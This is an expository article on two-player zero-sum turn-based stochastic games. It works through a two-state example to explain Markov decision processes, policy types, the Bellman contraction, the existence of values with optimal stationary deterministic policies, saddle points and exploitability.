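# Two-player zero-sum turn-based stochastic games: values, saddle points, and their place between Markov decision processes and extensive-form games

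## What is a turn-based stochastic game?

A turn-based stochastic game is a model of a multi-step contest between two players in which chance can play a part. The game is always in one of finitely many states, and each state belongs to one player, who chooses an action there. The action brings a reward and moves the game to a new state, often with some randomness. In the zero-sum form, one player's gain is the other's loss. In backgammon, for example, a state is the board position together with the dice roll, and the player who rolled chooses the move. Chess also fits the model, although it involves no chance.

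The model comes from game theory, but much of the recent work on it comes from computer science. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (2020) attributes the model's practical importance to the many problems that people can solve by translating them into such games, including checking that a system with random behaviour meets its specification. In verification problems of this kind, one player typically represents the controller and the other represents the worst-case behaviour of its environment.

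### One player: the Markov decision process

The one-player case of a turn-based stochastic game is a Markov decision process (MDP). A shopkeeper who decides every evening how much stock to order, without knowing tomorrow's demand, faces an MDP. An MDP has a finite set S of states (how much is on the shelves). In each state s, the decision-maker picks an action a from a finite set A(s) (how much to order) and earns a reward r(s, a). The next state is then drawn at random from a probability distribution p(· | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

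The decision-maker also needs a way of adding up rewards over time. The usual one is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1: a reward that arrives after t steps counts for γᵗ times its face value. The aim is then to make the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

as large as possible, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Because γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even if play never ends.

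The shopkeeper's customers are unpredictable, but they are not trying to ruin the shop. An MDP has no room for someone who is.

### Adding an opponent

To get a turn-based stochastic game, take an MDP and hand some of its states to a second player who wants the total to be small. The player who wants it large is Max and the other is Min. Formally, the game is a tuple G = (S₁, S₂, A, p, r, γ), where

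- S₁ is the finite set of states that belong to Max and S₂ the finite set that belong to Min. The two sets have no state in common, and S = S₁ ∪ S₂ is the set of all states;
- A(s) is, for each state s, a finite and non-empty set of actions open to the owner of s;
- p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the game moves to state s′ after action a in state s;
- r(s, a) is the reward that Max receives, and Min pays, when the owner of s takes action a;
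- γ is the discount factor, with 0 < γ < 1.

The game has only one reward function because it is zero-sum, so Min's reward is −r(s, a). *The complexity of interior point methods for solving discounted turn-based stochastic games* (2013) describes play as moving a pebble between states. The owner of the pebble's current state picks an action, and the pebble moves to a random new state according to that action's distribution. Both players always see the pebble and the actions the other has taken.

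If S₂ is empty, the game is an MDP. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) point out in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* that the game also reduces to an MDP if Min has only one action in each of its states, since Min then has no influence. If neither player ever has a choice of actions, the game is a Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between states without anyone controlling it.

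Despite the name, players in a turn-based stochastic game need not alternate. An action in one of Max's states can lead to another of Max's states, or back to the same one. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) gives several examples. In the board game Mancala, a player can earn another move. In a pursuit, a cornered evader may lose the ability to act. In network security, an attacker may control the game while a machine is vulnerable, and the defender can respond only at certain moments. Such games can be forced into strict alternation by bundling each run of moves into a single action, but the number of actions then grows exponentially with the length of the run. A player with ten options at each of three consecutive moves would have 1,000 bundled actions.

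Chance enters only through p. Many works instead give random events their own states. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024), for instance, describes a common form in which each state belongs to Maximizer, belongs to Minimizer or is random. The two forms describe the same games, but a separate random state adds an extra step, which should not be discounted in games with discounting.

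### The running example

The running example is a game with two states, A and B, and discount factor γ = 0.8.

| State | Owner | Action | Reward to Max | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Max | stop | 1 | play ends |
| A | Max | go | 0 | the game moves to B |
| B | Min | pay | 3 | play ends |
| B | Min | return | 1 | the game moves to A with probability 1/2; play ends with probability 1/2 |

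The formal definition has no rule for ending play, but a third state can represent the end. Its only action gives a reward of 0 and leads back to the same state, so once the pebble arrives, it stays there and all later rewards are 0. It doesn't matter which player owns this state, because there is only one action to choose.

Both players face a trade-off. At A, Max can take a guaranteed 1, or get nothing for the move and pass the game to Min in the hope of more. At B, Min can end the game by giving Max 3, or give Max 1 and risk Max getting another turn.

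### Kinds of policy

A policy is a rule for choosing a player's action whenever it is that player's turn. Policies differ in how much of the past they use and in whether they choose actions at random.

Farina's (2024) lecture notes, *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, classify policies by how much of the game's history they use. A history-dependent policy can depend on every state and action so far. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and time step. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it chooses actions with the same probabilities each time the game returns to that state. Every stationary policy is Markovian, and every Markovian policy is a special case of a history-dependent policy.

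Policies of each of these kinds can be deterministic or randomised. A deterministic policy always picks one action, while a randomised policy gives a probability to each available action. In the running example, "always go" is a stationary deterministic policy for Max, and "toss a fair coin at every visit to A, and go on heads" is a stationary randomised one. "Go on the first visit to A and stop on the second" is deterministic but not stationary. If play starts at A, the second visit can only come at step 2, so this policy needs to track only the time. In this example the current state and the time determine the entire past, so every policy is Markovian. This is not true of larger games where several routes lead to the same state at the same time.

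Stationary deterministic policies are the easiest to handle, because each one specifies a single action per state and there are only finitely many of them. In the running example, Max and Min have two each, which makes four pairs. But a game with 30 states and two actions in each has more than a billion pairs. History-dependent policies are infinite in number even in the running example, because play can go on for any number of rounds. The subject is manageable because every discounted game of this kind has a value, and both players have optimal policies that are stationary and deterministic.

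That fact depends on the game having no fixed number of steps. Farina notes that stationary policies are typically not optimal when the number is fixed, because good play then depends on how many steps remain. If the running example lasted one step, "go" would earn Max nothing, even if it would be a good choice in a longer game.

Game theorists usually write "strategy" and "pure" where people who work on MDPs write "policy" and "deterministic". The meaning of "positional" varies between papers. Hansen and colleagues use it for policies that are both stationary and deterministic, whereas Kiefer and colleagues allow positional policies to randomise.

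### What a pair of policies earns

Once Max has settled on a policy π and Min on a policy σ, only chance is left to determine how play goes, and each starting state has an expected discounted reward:

v(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with play starting at s, Max following π and Min following σ.

If both policies are stationary, the state values can be found by solving linear equations instead of adding up the infinite sum. A state's value under the two policies equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and the equations always have exactly one solution, v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where v is the vector of state values, P holds the transition probabilities under the two policies, r holds the rewards, and I is the identity matrix. Hansen and colleagues write this formula with costs in place of rewards.

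Suppose Max always goes and Min always returns. The equations are

v(A) = 0 + 0.8 · v(B)

v(B) = 1 + 0.8 · (½ · v(A) + ½ · 0) = 1 + 0.4 · v(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(A) = 0.8 + 0.32 · v(A), so v(A) = 0.8/0.68 = 20/17 ≈ 1.18 and v(B) = 25/17 ≈ 1.47.

When play starts at A and Min always returns, Max earns 1 by always stopping. Going on the first visit and stopping on the second earns Max 0.8 × (1 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.12, and tossing a fair coin at every visit to choose between them earns 15/14, or about 1.07.

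The coin-tossing figure differs from the average of 1 and 20/17, about 1.09, because Max tosses again at each visit to A. To earn that average, Max would have to toss once, before play begins, and then always stop or always go. Game theorists call a single random choice among complete plans a "mixed strategy", and fresh randomness at each decision a "behavioural strategy". Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* shows that in an MDP each kind can reproduce whatever the other does, though this may require memory. Here Max can imitate the single toss by tossing a coin on the first visit to A and always going on later visits, since a return to A means that the first toss came up "go". This policy is not stationary, because Max's choice depends on whether A has been visited before.

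If Min plays a fixed stationary policy, Max faces an ordinary MDP in which Min's states are part of the environment. The same holds with the roles reversed. Much of the theory of these games uses this reduction, alternating between the two players.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

In games, it is often more natural to read a discount factor γ as the probability that play continues after each round than as a measure of impatience or an interest rate. Loff and Skomra (2024) note in *Smoothed Analysis of Deterministic Discounted and Mean-Payoff Games* that discounting by γ amounts to stopping the game with probability 1 − γ after every round and counting all rewards in full until then. The game is still running after t rounds with probability γᵗ, so a reward due after t rounds contributes γᵗ times its size to the expected total.

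In the running example, γ = 0.8 means that play ends with probability 0.2 after each step, whatever the players do. If nothing else ended the game, it would last five steps on average. When "always go" is played against "always return", the game reaches B from A with probability 0.8, and Max collects 1 there. From B it gets back to A with probability ½ × 0.8 = 0.4. A full loop from A to A therefore has probability 0.32, and Max's expected total is 0.8 × (1 + 0.32 + 0.32² + …) = 0.8/0.68 = 20/17, as before.

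The two readings give the same average payoff, but the payoffs of individual plays can differ. Suppose Max goes and Min pays. With discounting, a game that starts at A is worth exactly 2.4 to Max every time. With random stopping, Max gets 3 with probability 4/5 and nothing otherwise, which averages 2.4. A risk-averse player would not treat the two as equal, but the theory assumes that players care only about the average.

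Random stopping is also the older idea. The field's founding paper, *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953), used it instead of a discount factor. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) describes the original set-up, in which every choice of moves in every state has a positive probability of ending the game at once. This probability may vary with the state and moves. If s is the smallest of these probabilities and M is the largest possible payment in one step, the expected total cannot exceed M/s. In the running example, M = 3 and s = 0.2, so the bound is 15.

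A game in this older form becomes a discounted one if we set γ = 1 − s, divide every probability of moving on to another state by 1 − s, and send any remaining probability to the end state. In the stopping version of the running example, "return" leads to A with probability 0.4, and dividing by 0.8 gives the one half in the table.

Discounting conventions vary, and they change the numerical values. Neyman multiplies the whole sum by 1 − γ, as do Hansen and Nie (2025) in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*. This keeps the total within the range of the single rewards and would turn 20/17 into 4/17. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, writes λ for 1 − γ, so a "discount factor" that tends to 0 in that chapter means that γ tends to 1 and the players care more and more about the distant future. Sign conventions also vary. Hansen and colleagues use costs instead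 of rewards, and their player 1 minimises. Anderson and colleagues credit each reward to the player who has just moved, so "pay" in the running example would have a reward of −3.

### Origins and names

Shapley's paper introduced stochastic games. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes Shapley's model, in which both players choose simultaneously in every state, as the first general dynamic model of a game. Hansen and Nie report that Shapley also considered the turn-based case, in which only one player has a real choice in each state, and noted that deterministic stationary policies are enough for such games. Richard Bellman was developing the theory of MDPs at about the same time.

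In 1957 Dean Gillette studied games scored by the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. According to Loff and Skomra, Gillette turned to turn-based games after finding a simultaneous-move game of this kind in which no stationary policy is optimal. Gillette's proof that turn-based games do have optimal stationary policies contained an error, which Liggett and Lippman repaired in 1969. In 1992 Anne Condon brought turn-based games into complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, through simple stochastic games, in which only the probability of reaching a target state matters. Kiefer and colleagues place the first studies of turn-based games in the 1980s and 90s, which fits the interest from computer science but leaves out the earlier work of Shapley and Gillette.

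Turn-based stochastic games have several names because several communities study them. Economists and mathematicians tend to write "perfect-information stochastic game", and Hansen and Nie give "turn-based" as a synonym. However, Kiefer and colleagues also apply "perfect information" to games with simultaneous moves, as long as both players see the moves afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the name "alternating Markov game" is common, sometimes for games where the players strictly alternate turns.

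The name "2½-player game" comes from the verification literature. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, explain that chance counts as half a player, which makes an MDP a 1½-player game. "BWR-game" stands for black, white and random, the three kinds of position in the version where chance has its own states. Kiefer and colleagues give "switching-control game" as another synonym, but in older work the term often refers to a wider class of games, in which one player controls the transitions in each state while both can still affect the reward.

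## Why does every such game have a value and deterministic optimal policies?

Suppose Max had to announce a policy before play began, and Min could then pick the most damaging reply. The most that Max can secure from a state s under these rules is the lower value of s. Now reverse the order, so that Min announces first and Max replies. The least that Min can hold Max to is the upper value:

lower value of s = sup over π of ( inf over σ of v(s) )

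upper value of s = inf over σ of ( sup over π of v(s) )

Here v(s) is the expected discounted reward under the pair (π, σ). "Sup" and "inf" extend the maximum and minimum to infinite sets of policies, where a best policy might not exist. Announcing a policy first never helps a player, so the lower value cannot exceed the upper one. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) defines a game as having a value when the two are equal.

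In a discounted turn-based game, the lower and upper values are always equal, and each player has a single deterministic stationary policy that guarantees this common value against every opponent, including one who randomises or remembers the whole history. Some other games have no such value. In one round of rock-paper-scissors without randomising, whoever announces first loses, so the lower value is a loss for Max and the upper value is a win. The proof for discounted turn-based games sets up one equation per state, shows that the equations have exactly one solution, and then shows that each player can guarantee the values in that solution.

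### The Bellman operator

Take any table v that assigns a number v(s) to each state. The Bellman operator T turns it into a new table:

(Tv)(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ], if s belongs to Max

(Tv)(s) = min over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ], if s belongs to Min

The sums run over all next states s′. The bracket is what action a would be worth if the game ended one step later with a final payment of v(s′). Attia and Oliu-Barton call the version for simultaneous moves the Shapley operator. In the running example, where the end state always has value 0, the two formulas become

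(Tv)(A) = max( 1, 0.8 · v(B) )

(Tv)(B) = min( 3, 1 + 0.4 · v(A) )

Applying T once to a table of zeros gives 1 for A and 1 for B, the values of the one-step game. A second application gives 1 and 1.4, the values of the two-step game, and a third gives 1.12 and 1.4. At A, Max should therefore stop when one or two steps remain and go when three or more remain. This dependence on the time remaining is why stationary policies fail in games of fixed length.

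A game with no fixed length always has the same amount of play ahead of it. So if such a game has a table of values v, one more step of best play should leave v unchanged, which means v should be a fixed point of T, satisfying v = Tv.

### Why there is exactly one fixed point

The operator T is monotone, meaning that if u(s) ≤ v(s) in every state, then (Tu)(s) ≤ (Tv)(s) in every state. This holds because probabilities are never negative, so raising entries of v cannot lower any bracket, and the maximum or minimum of a list cannot fall when none of its entries falls. In addition, adding a constant c to every entry of v adds γc to every entry of Tv, because the probabilities of the next states sum to 1.

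Let d be the largest difference between two tables u and v in any state. Then u ≤ v + d everywhere. Monotonicity gives Tu ≤ T(v + d), and by the second property the right-hand side equals Tv + γd. Swapping u and v gives Tv ≤ Tu + γd. Tu and Tv therefore differ by at most γd in any state. This makes T a contraction, a map that shrinks distances by a fixed factor.

We can check this with two tables, one with 0 at both A and B and the other with 10 at both. The operator maps the first to (1, 1) and the second to (8, 3). The largest difference falls from 10 to 7, which is within the bound of 8.

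The same argument works for an MDP, where every state has a maximum. Replacing some of the maxima with minima does not affect this stage of the proof, because the minimum of a list is monotone in its entries, just as the maximum is.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point. Suppose we start from any table and apply T repeatedly. If the first application changes no entry by more than d, the nth changes none by more than γⁿ⁻¹d. All the changes after the nth therefore add up to at most γⁿd/(1 − γ), which tends to 0. So the tables converge to a limit v\*, and Tv\* = v\* because T sends nearby tables to nearby tables. To see that v\* is the only fixed point, let d be the largest difference between the entries of two fixed points. Applying T leaves both unchanged but also brings them within γd of each other, so d ≤ γd, and d must be 0. Avrachenkov, Ejov and colleagues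 (2017), in *Ordered Field Property for Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, use the theorem in the same way for the simultaneous-move operator. Applying T repeatedly is also a way to compute v\*, known as value iteration.

In the running example the fixed point is v\*(A) = 20/17 ≈ 1.176 and v\*(B) = 25/17 ≈ 1.471:

max( 1, 0.8 × 25/17 ) = max( 1, 20/17 ) = 20/17, attained by "go"

min( 3, 1 + 0.4 × 20/17 ) = min( 3, 25/17 ) = 25/17, attained by "return"

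These are the first section's values for "always go" against "always return". The other pairs of policies do not give fixed points. For instance, if Max always stops and Min always returns, A has value 1 and B has value 1.4. The operator then changes A's value to 1.12, because going to B would give Max more than stopping.

### Why each player can secure the fixed point

So far v\* is only the solution of an equation. To connect it with play, let π\* be the policy that takes an action attaining the maximum at v\* in each of Max's states, and let σ\* be the policy that takes an action attaining the minimum at v\* in each of Min's states. If several actions tie, any of them will do. Both policies are stationary and deterministic by construction. In the running example, they are "always go" and "always return".

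The claim is that if Max follows π\*, the expected total from any starting state s₀ is at least v\*(s₀), whatever Min does. To see why, keep a running account of the game. After t steps, let

Mₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗ v\*(sₜ),

which is the discounted reward so far plus the discounted worth of the current state according to v\*. At the start, M₀ = v\*(s₀). The next step changes the account by

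γᵗ [ rₜ + γ v\*(sₜ₊₁) − v\*(sₜ) ].

If the current state belongs to Max, π\* takes a maximising action, so the expected change is zero because v\* = Tv\*. If it belongs to Min, v\*(sₜ) is the smallest expected value of rₜ + γv\*(sₜ₊₁) over the actions there, so the expected change is at least zero. Min can't get below this by randomising, because an average of numbers that are all at least v\*(sₜ) is itself at least v\*(sₜ). Memory doesn't help Min either, because the past may affect which action Min picks, but the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

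So the account never falls on average, and after n steps

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ ] + γⁿ E[ v\*(sₙ) ] ≥ v\*(s₀).

As n grows, the second term vanishes, because v\* takes only finitely many values and γⁿ tends to 0. The first term tends to the expected discounted reward of the whole game, which is therefore at least v\*(s₀).

The argument for Min is symmetric. If Min follows σ\*, the account never rises on average, so no policy of Max can earn more than v\*(s₀). The lower value is therefore at least v\*(s₀) and the upper value is at most v\*(s₀). Since the lower value cannot exceed the upper one, both equal v\*(s₀). So the game has value v\*, and (π\*, σ\*) is a saddle point.

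Shapley's original argument uses the same idea but cuts the game off at a late step. In Kalogiannis's version, the players agree to end the game at step t with a final payment equal to the value of the rest of the game. With this payment, the stationary policies are clearly optimal. The last part of the proof shows that the effect of removing the payment shrinks as t grows.

The account also gives the exact loss from a mistake. In the running example, if Min chooses "pay" at B, Min gives up 3 where the game is worth 25/17, a loss of 26/17. Suppose Max always goes and Min returns on the first visit to B but pays on the second. Play reaches that second visit at step 3 with probability 1/2, so the mistake gains Max ½ × 0.8³ × 26/17 ≈ 0.392. Adding this to 20/17 gives 1.568, which agrees with the direct calculation 0.8 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 3). Similarly, Max loses 3/17 by stopping at A. If Max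 stops on the second visit, which occurs at step 2 with probability 1/2, the loss is ½ × 0.8² × 3/17 ≈ 0.056. This is why going once and then stopping earned 1.12 instead of 1.176.

### Where turn-taking matters

In a turn-based game, each state gives one player a finite list of numbers to choose from, one for each action. Some action attains the largest number, and no weighted average of the list can exceed it. Likewise, some action attains the smallest, and no weighted average can be below it. This is the only place where the proof uses the rule that players take turns, and it is why neither player needs to randomise. It also means that neither player needs to keep their strategy secret, so Max could publish π\* before the game without losing anything.

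When both players move at once, each state has a table of numbers instead of a list, with Max choosing the row and Min the column. The value of this one-round game replaces the maximum or minimum in the operator. The operator still contracts by a factor of γ and has a fixed point, and each player can still guarantee the value. But optimal play in the one-round game may require randomization, so the policies the proof gives may be random too.

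This more general statement, that every such game has a value and both players have optimal stationary policies, is the main theorem of Shapley's 1953 paper. The turn-based result, which Shapley also noted, follows because when only one player has a choice, the table has a single row or a single column, and its value is its smallest or largest entry.

### Unique values, several policies

The value is unique because T has only one fixed point, but optimal policies need not be unique. If "stop" gave a reward of 20/17 instead of 1 in the running example, stopping and going would be equally good for Max at A. Max could then choose either on any visit, or toss a coin, and v\* would stay the same.

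If two pairs of policies are optimal, then Max's policy from one and Min's policy from the other also form an optimal pair (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2018, *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences*). The players therefore do not have to coordinate when there are several optimal policies.

Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* shows that a pair of deterministic stationary policies in a turn-based game is optimal exactly when its payoffs equal the value of the game in every state. This test fails for one-round games with simultaneous moves. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, and rock against rock pays 0, but always playing rock is not optimal because it loses to paper. The test works in turn-based games because v\*(s) is the maximum or minimum over the actions in state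 s. If a pair earns v\* in every state, then the action it chooses in s, followed by v\*, gives v\*(s), so that action attains the maximum or minimum.

### One policy pair for every starting state

Nothing in the proof depends on where play begins, so the same pair (π\*, σ\*) is optimal from every state. This isn't obvious in advance, because an action at A might be good for Max when play starts at A but bad when it starts at B.

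A lemma of Raghavan's rules this out in a strong form. Divide the actions at one of Max's states into two groups, X and Y, and consider two games, one in which Max may use only the actions in X at that state and one in which Max may use only those in Y. One of these games is at least as good for Max as the other from every starting state, and the full game has the same values as the better one. This is because the full game has an optimal policy that uses a single action at that state. If that action is in X, removing Y leaves every value unchanged, whereas removing X may lower some values. The same argument applies with the groups swapped if the action is in Y.

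In the running example, the values at A and B are 1 and 1.4 if Max can only stop, and 20/17 and 25/17 if Max can only go, which are higher in both states. The lemma fails when players move simultaneously. In matching pennies, Max wins if the two coins match. Max loses every round if restricted to only heads or only tails, but can break even with both options available.

### Rational values

If the rewards, the transition probabilities and γ are all rational, the value of every state is also rational. This is because some pair of deterministic stationary policies attains the value, and the payoffs of any such pair solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. Attia and Oliu-Barton use Cramer's rule to write the solution as a ratio of two determinants. In the running example, the determinant of I − γP for states A and B is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. The numerators are 0.8 for A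 and 1 for B, which gives 0.8/0.68 = 20/17 and 1/0.68 = 25/17.

When players move simultaneously, a stochastic game with rational data can have an irrational value. Hermann Weyl showed that one-round games with rational payoffs have rational values, but Avrachenkov and colleagues report that Shapley already remarked that this does not carry over to stochastic games. Raghavan gives an example with two states, a discount factor of 1/2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3, whose value in the first state is (2√13 − 4)/3, or about 1.07. The square root appears because the players must randomise with probabilities that depend on the value, which makes the equation for the value quadratic.

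Avrachenkov and colleagues list turn-based games as one of at least five classes of stochastic games known to have rational values when their data are rational. For games without special structure, they prove the weaker result that the values are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients) if the data are. A computer can write down a rational value exactly. Raghavan similarly notes that when the solution can be obtained from the data by finitely many arithmetic operations, there is hope of an algorithm that finds it exactly in finitely many steps.

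### Finitely many policies to consider

By the theorem, a search for optimal play can be limited to deterministic stationary policies. There are finitely many of these, and Gimbert and Zielonka note that this often directly implies that the values are computable. One can in principle list all pairs of policies, solve the linear equations for each, and keep a pair whose payoffs satisfy v = Tv. The list grows exponentially with the number of states, so this shows that the problem can be solved but not that it can be solved quickly.

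The theorem also implies that in discounted games, a player who remembers only the current state is at no disadvantage. Attia and Oliu-Barton remark that it makes no difference in these games whether players see each other's past actions.

### Which assumptions carry the proof

Finite action sets guarantee that some action attains the maximum or minimum. Suppose instead that Max could name any whole number n ≥ 1 and receive 1 − 1/n, after which the game ended. The value would be 1, since Max could get as close to 1 as desired, but no policy would attain it.

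With finitely many states and actions, the rewards have a largest absolute value R. All values then lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), which is why the last term of the account vanishes. With infinitely many states, the rewards could grow along the way. For example, if the reward doubles at every step along a chain of states, the discounted sum diverges with a discount factor of 0.8. But if the rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions, the same argument works for infinitely many states.

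The most important condition is γ < 1. Without it, the equations may not determine the value. In the running example, the end state's only action gives a reward of 0 and leads back to the same state, so its equation is v = γv. The only solution is 0 when γ = 0.8, but every number is a solution when γ = 1.

### From one player to two

Gimbert and Zielonka reach the same conclusion without using a contraction. They fix a rule for scoring plays, which may be discounting or another rule, and prove that if every one-player game under this rule has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, then both players have such policies in every two-player turn-based game under the same rule. Discounted MDPs have such policies, so discounted turn-based games do too.

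The main device in the proof is to choose one state and copy the rest of the game once for each action available there. Play can move between copies only through the chosen state, so the current copy shows which action was last taken there. A stationary policy in the enlarged game can therefore do what would take some memory in the original. The theorem applies even to preferences that no numerical payoff can express, provided that the two players rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

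The condition on one-player games does not always hold. Gimbert and Zielonka give an example, which they credit to Florian Horn, where Max is the only player and has a choice at only one state, between idling and trying. Each try produces a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, and Max wins if the play contains at least one 1 and no 2. The best policy is to try once and then idle forever, which wins with probability 1/2 but requires Max to remember whether the try has already happened. Every stationary policy, randomised or not, wins with probability 0, because it either never tries and so never produces a 1, or keeps trying with some fixed probability and eventually produces a 2.

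## What does a saddle point guarantee, and why must the players' interests be opposed?

Write v(s; π, σ) for the expected discounted reward from state s when Max follows π and Min follows σ. A pair (π\*, σ\*) is a saddle point if

v(s; π, σ\*) ≤ v(s; π\*, σ\*) ≤ v(s; π\*, σ)

for every state s, every policy π of Max and every policy σ of Min. By the left-hand inequality, Max cannot gain by abandoning π\* while Min keeps to σ\*. By the right-hand one, Min cannot lower the payoff by abandoning σ\* while Max keeps to π\*. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other, which is how Gimbert and Zielonka define an optimal pair.

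The inequalities cover every possible policy, including those that randomise or use the history, but only a few need checking. Against a fixed stationary policy, the other player faces an MDP, and every discounted MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every state. If no deviation of that simple kind pays, no deviation does. In the running example, this leaves two policies for each player. The payoffs when play starts at A are:

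| | Min pays | Min returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Max stops** | 1 | 1 |
| **Max goes** | 2.4 | 20/17 ≈ 1.176 |

The entry for (go, return) is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row, so this pair is a saddle point. The other three pairs are not, because Max would switch from "stop" to "go" in either column, and Min would switch from "pay" to "return" in the bottom row. The same pair is the saddle point when play starts at B.

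A saddle-point policy protects its owner against the worst case, but it may not earn the most against a weak opponent. Suppose "stop" gave Max 2 instead of 1. Stopping would then be optimal and earn 2 against anyone. Going would earn 2.4 against an opponent who always pays, but at most 1.44 if the opponent switched to "return".

### Swapping policies and measuring mistakes

The previous section mentioned that players can mix policies from different optimal pairs. The proof is a chain of saddle-point inequalities. If (π₁, σ₁) and (π₂, σ₂) are both saddle points, then from any state

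v(π₁, σ₁) ≤ v(π₁, σ₂) ≤ v(π₂, σ₂) ≤ v(π₂, σ₁) ≤ v(π₁, σ₁).

The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal. Max cannot earn more than v(π₂, σ₂) against σ₂, and Min cannot push the payoff below v(π₁, σ₁) against π₁. Since (π₁, σ₂) has the same payoff as both pairs, it is also a saddle point. We can therefore call a single policy optimal without naming the policy it is paired with.

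Outside zero-sum games, combining policies from different equilibria can fail badly. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

For policies that are not optimal, the natural measure of error is exploitability, the amount that best responses can gain. For a pair (π, σ) and a given starting state, it is

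(most that Max can earn against σ) − (least that Min can concede against π).

This is the sum of what Max and Min could each gain by deviating alone. In the running example, from A:

| Pair | Payoff | Max's gain from deviating | Min's gain from deviating | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (stop, pay) | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| (stop, return) | 1 | 0.176 | 0 | 0.176 |
| (go, pay) | 2.4 | 0 | 1.224 | 1.224 |
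| (go, return) | 1.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of the game always lies between the two terms of the difference, so if a policy pair's exploitability is at most ε, each player's policy secures the value to within ε. Computing exploitability requires solving two MDPs but not knowing the value, which makes it a convenient way to certify a proposed solution.

In the first row of the table, Min gains nothing by deviating, even though "pay" is the worse of its two policies, because Max stops at A and play never reaches B. The error appears in Max's column, because Max could go to B and collect 3.

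### One starting state or all of them

A pair can satisfy the saddle-point inequalities from one state and fail them at another. If the reward for "stop" is raised to 2.5, the pair (stop, pay) gives Max 2.5 from A. Max would get only 2.4 by going, and Min's choice has no effect while Max stops, so the pair is a saddle point from A. At B, paying gives Max 3, while returning would give Max only 2, made up of 1 immediately and 0.4 × 2.5 later, so the pair is not a saddle point there. The pair (stop, return) also gives Max 2.5 from A, and it is a saddle point from both states.

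Min's bad plan does Min no harm as long as Max stops. But if Max goes by mistake, "pay" gives Max 2.4, whereas "return" would have given Max only 1.6.

An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' policies are still in equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that those policies would never produce. When both policies are stationary, play after any history depends only on the current state, so subgame perfection means that the policies are in equilibrium from every state. Such an equilibrium is usually called Markov perfect, which Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) shorten to "perfect" in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, identifies subgame perfection with Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state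 play has reached.

The pair from the existence proof is perfect. But *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) notes that a Nash equilibrium found by listing complete policies in one table, as above, is in general not Markov perfect, because play never visits some states.

In a zero-sum game, all saddle points from A have the same payoff at A. When the players' interests are not opposed, planned behaviour in unvisited states can change the outcome. Suppose stopping at A gives the first player 1 and the second player 3, while going leads to B, where the second player can share (2 each) or fight (0 each). If the second player plans to fight, the first does best to stop, and these strategies form an equilibrium from A. But if play reached B, the second player would do better to share. In the perfect equilibrium, the first player goes, the second shares,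 and both receive 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

If the starting state is random and every state has positive probability, the distinction disappears for exact equilibria. A best response to a stationary policy is best from all states at once, so a policy that does worse from any state also does worse on average. The distinction remains for approximate equilibria, because with S equally likely starting states, an average gain of ε from deviating could mean a gain of Sε at a single state.

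### Why von Neumann's theorem is not enough

Von Neumann's minimax theorem is the classic reason for a zero-sum game to have a value. In the general form that Attia and Oliu-Barton use, the theorem requires compact sets of choices and a continuous payoff that is concave in Max's choice and convex in Min's. Randomised stationary policies form compact sets and the payoff is continuous, but it need not be concave in Max's policy or convex in Min's.

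Let Max go with probability p at every visit to A while Min always returns. Then v(A) = (1 − p) · 1 + p · 0.8 · (1 + 0.4 · v(A)), which gives

v(A) = (1 − 0.2p) / (1 − 0.32p).

This function is convex in p, but the theorem requires it to be concave. A fair coin toss at every visit (p = 1/2) earns Max less than the average of always stopping and always going, which is impossible for a concave function. The condition on Min's side also fails. If Max always goes and Min returns with probability q, the payoff from A is 0.8 × (3 − 2q)/(1 − 0.32q), which is concave in q where the theorem requires convexity.

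In general, the payoff of two stationary policies is a ratio of determinants that both depend on the policies. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, show that when a player shifts probability from one action to another in a single state, the payoff may curve either way but always moves in one direction. If a complete switch would gain Δ, a switch with probability θ gains between (1 − γ)θΔ and θΔ/(1 − γ), a property they call "pseudo-linear". In the running example, this means no p strictly between 0 and 1 can beat both endpoints. They also construct a game in which the payoff no longer moves in one direction once a player changes policy in several states at once.

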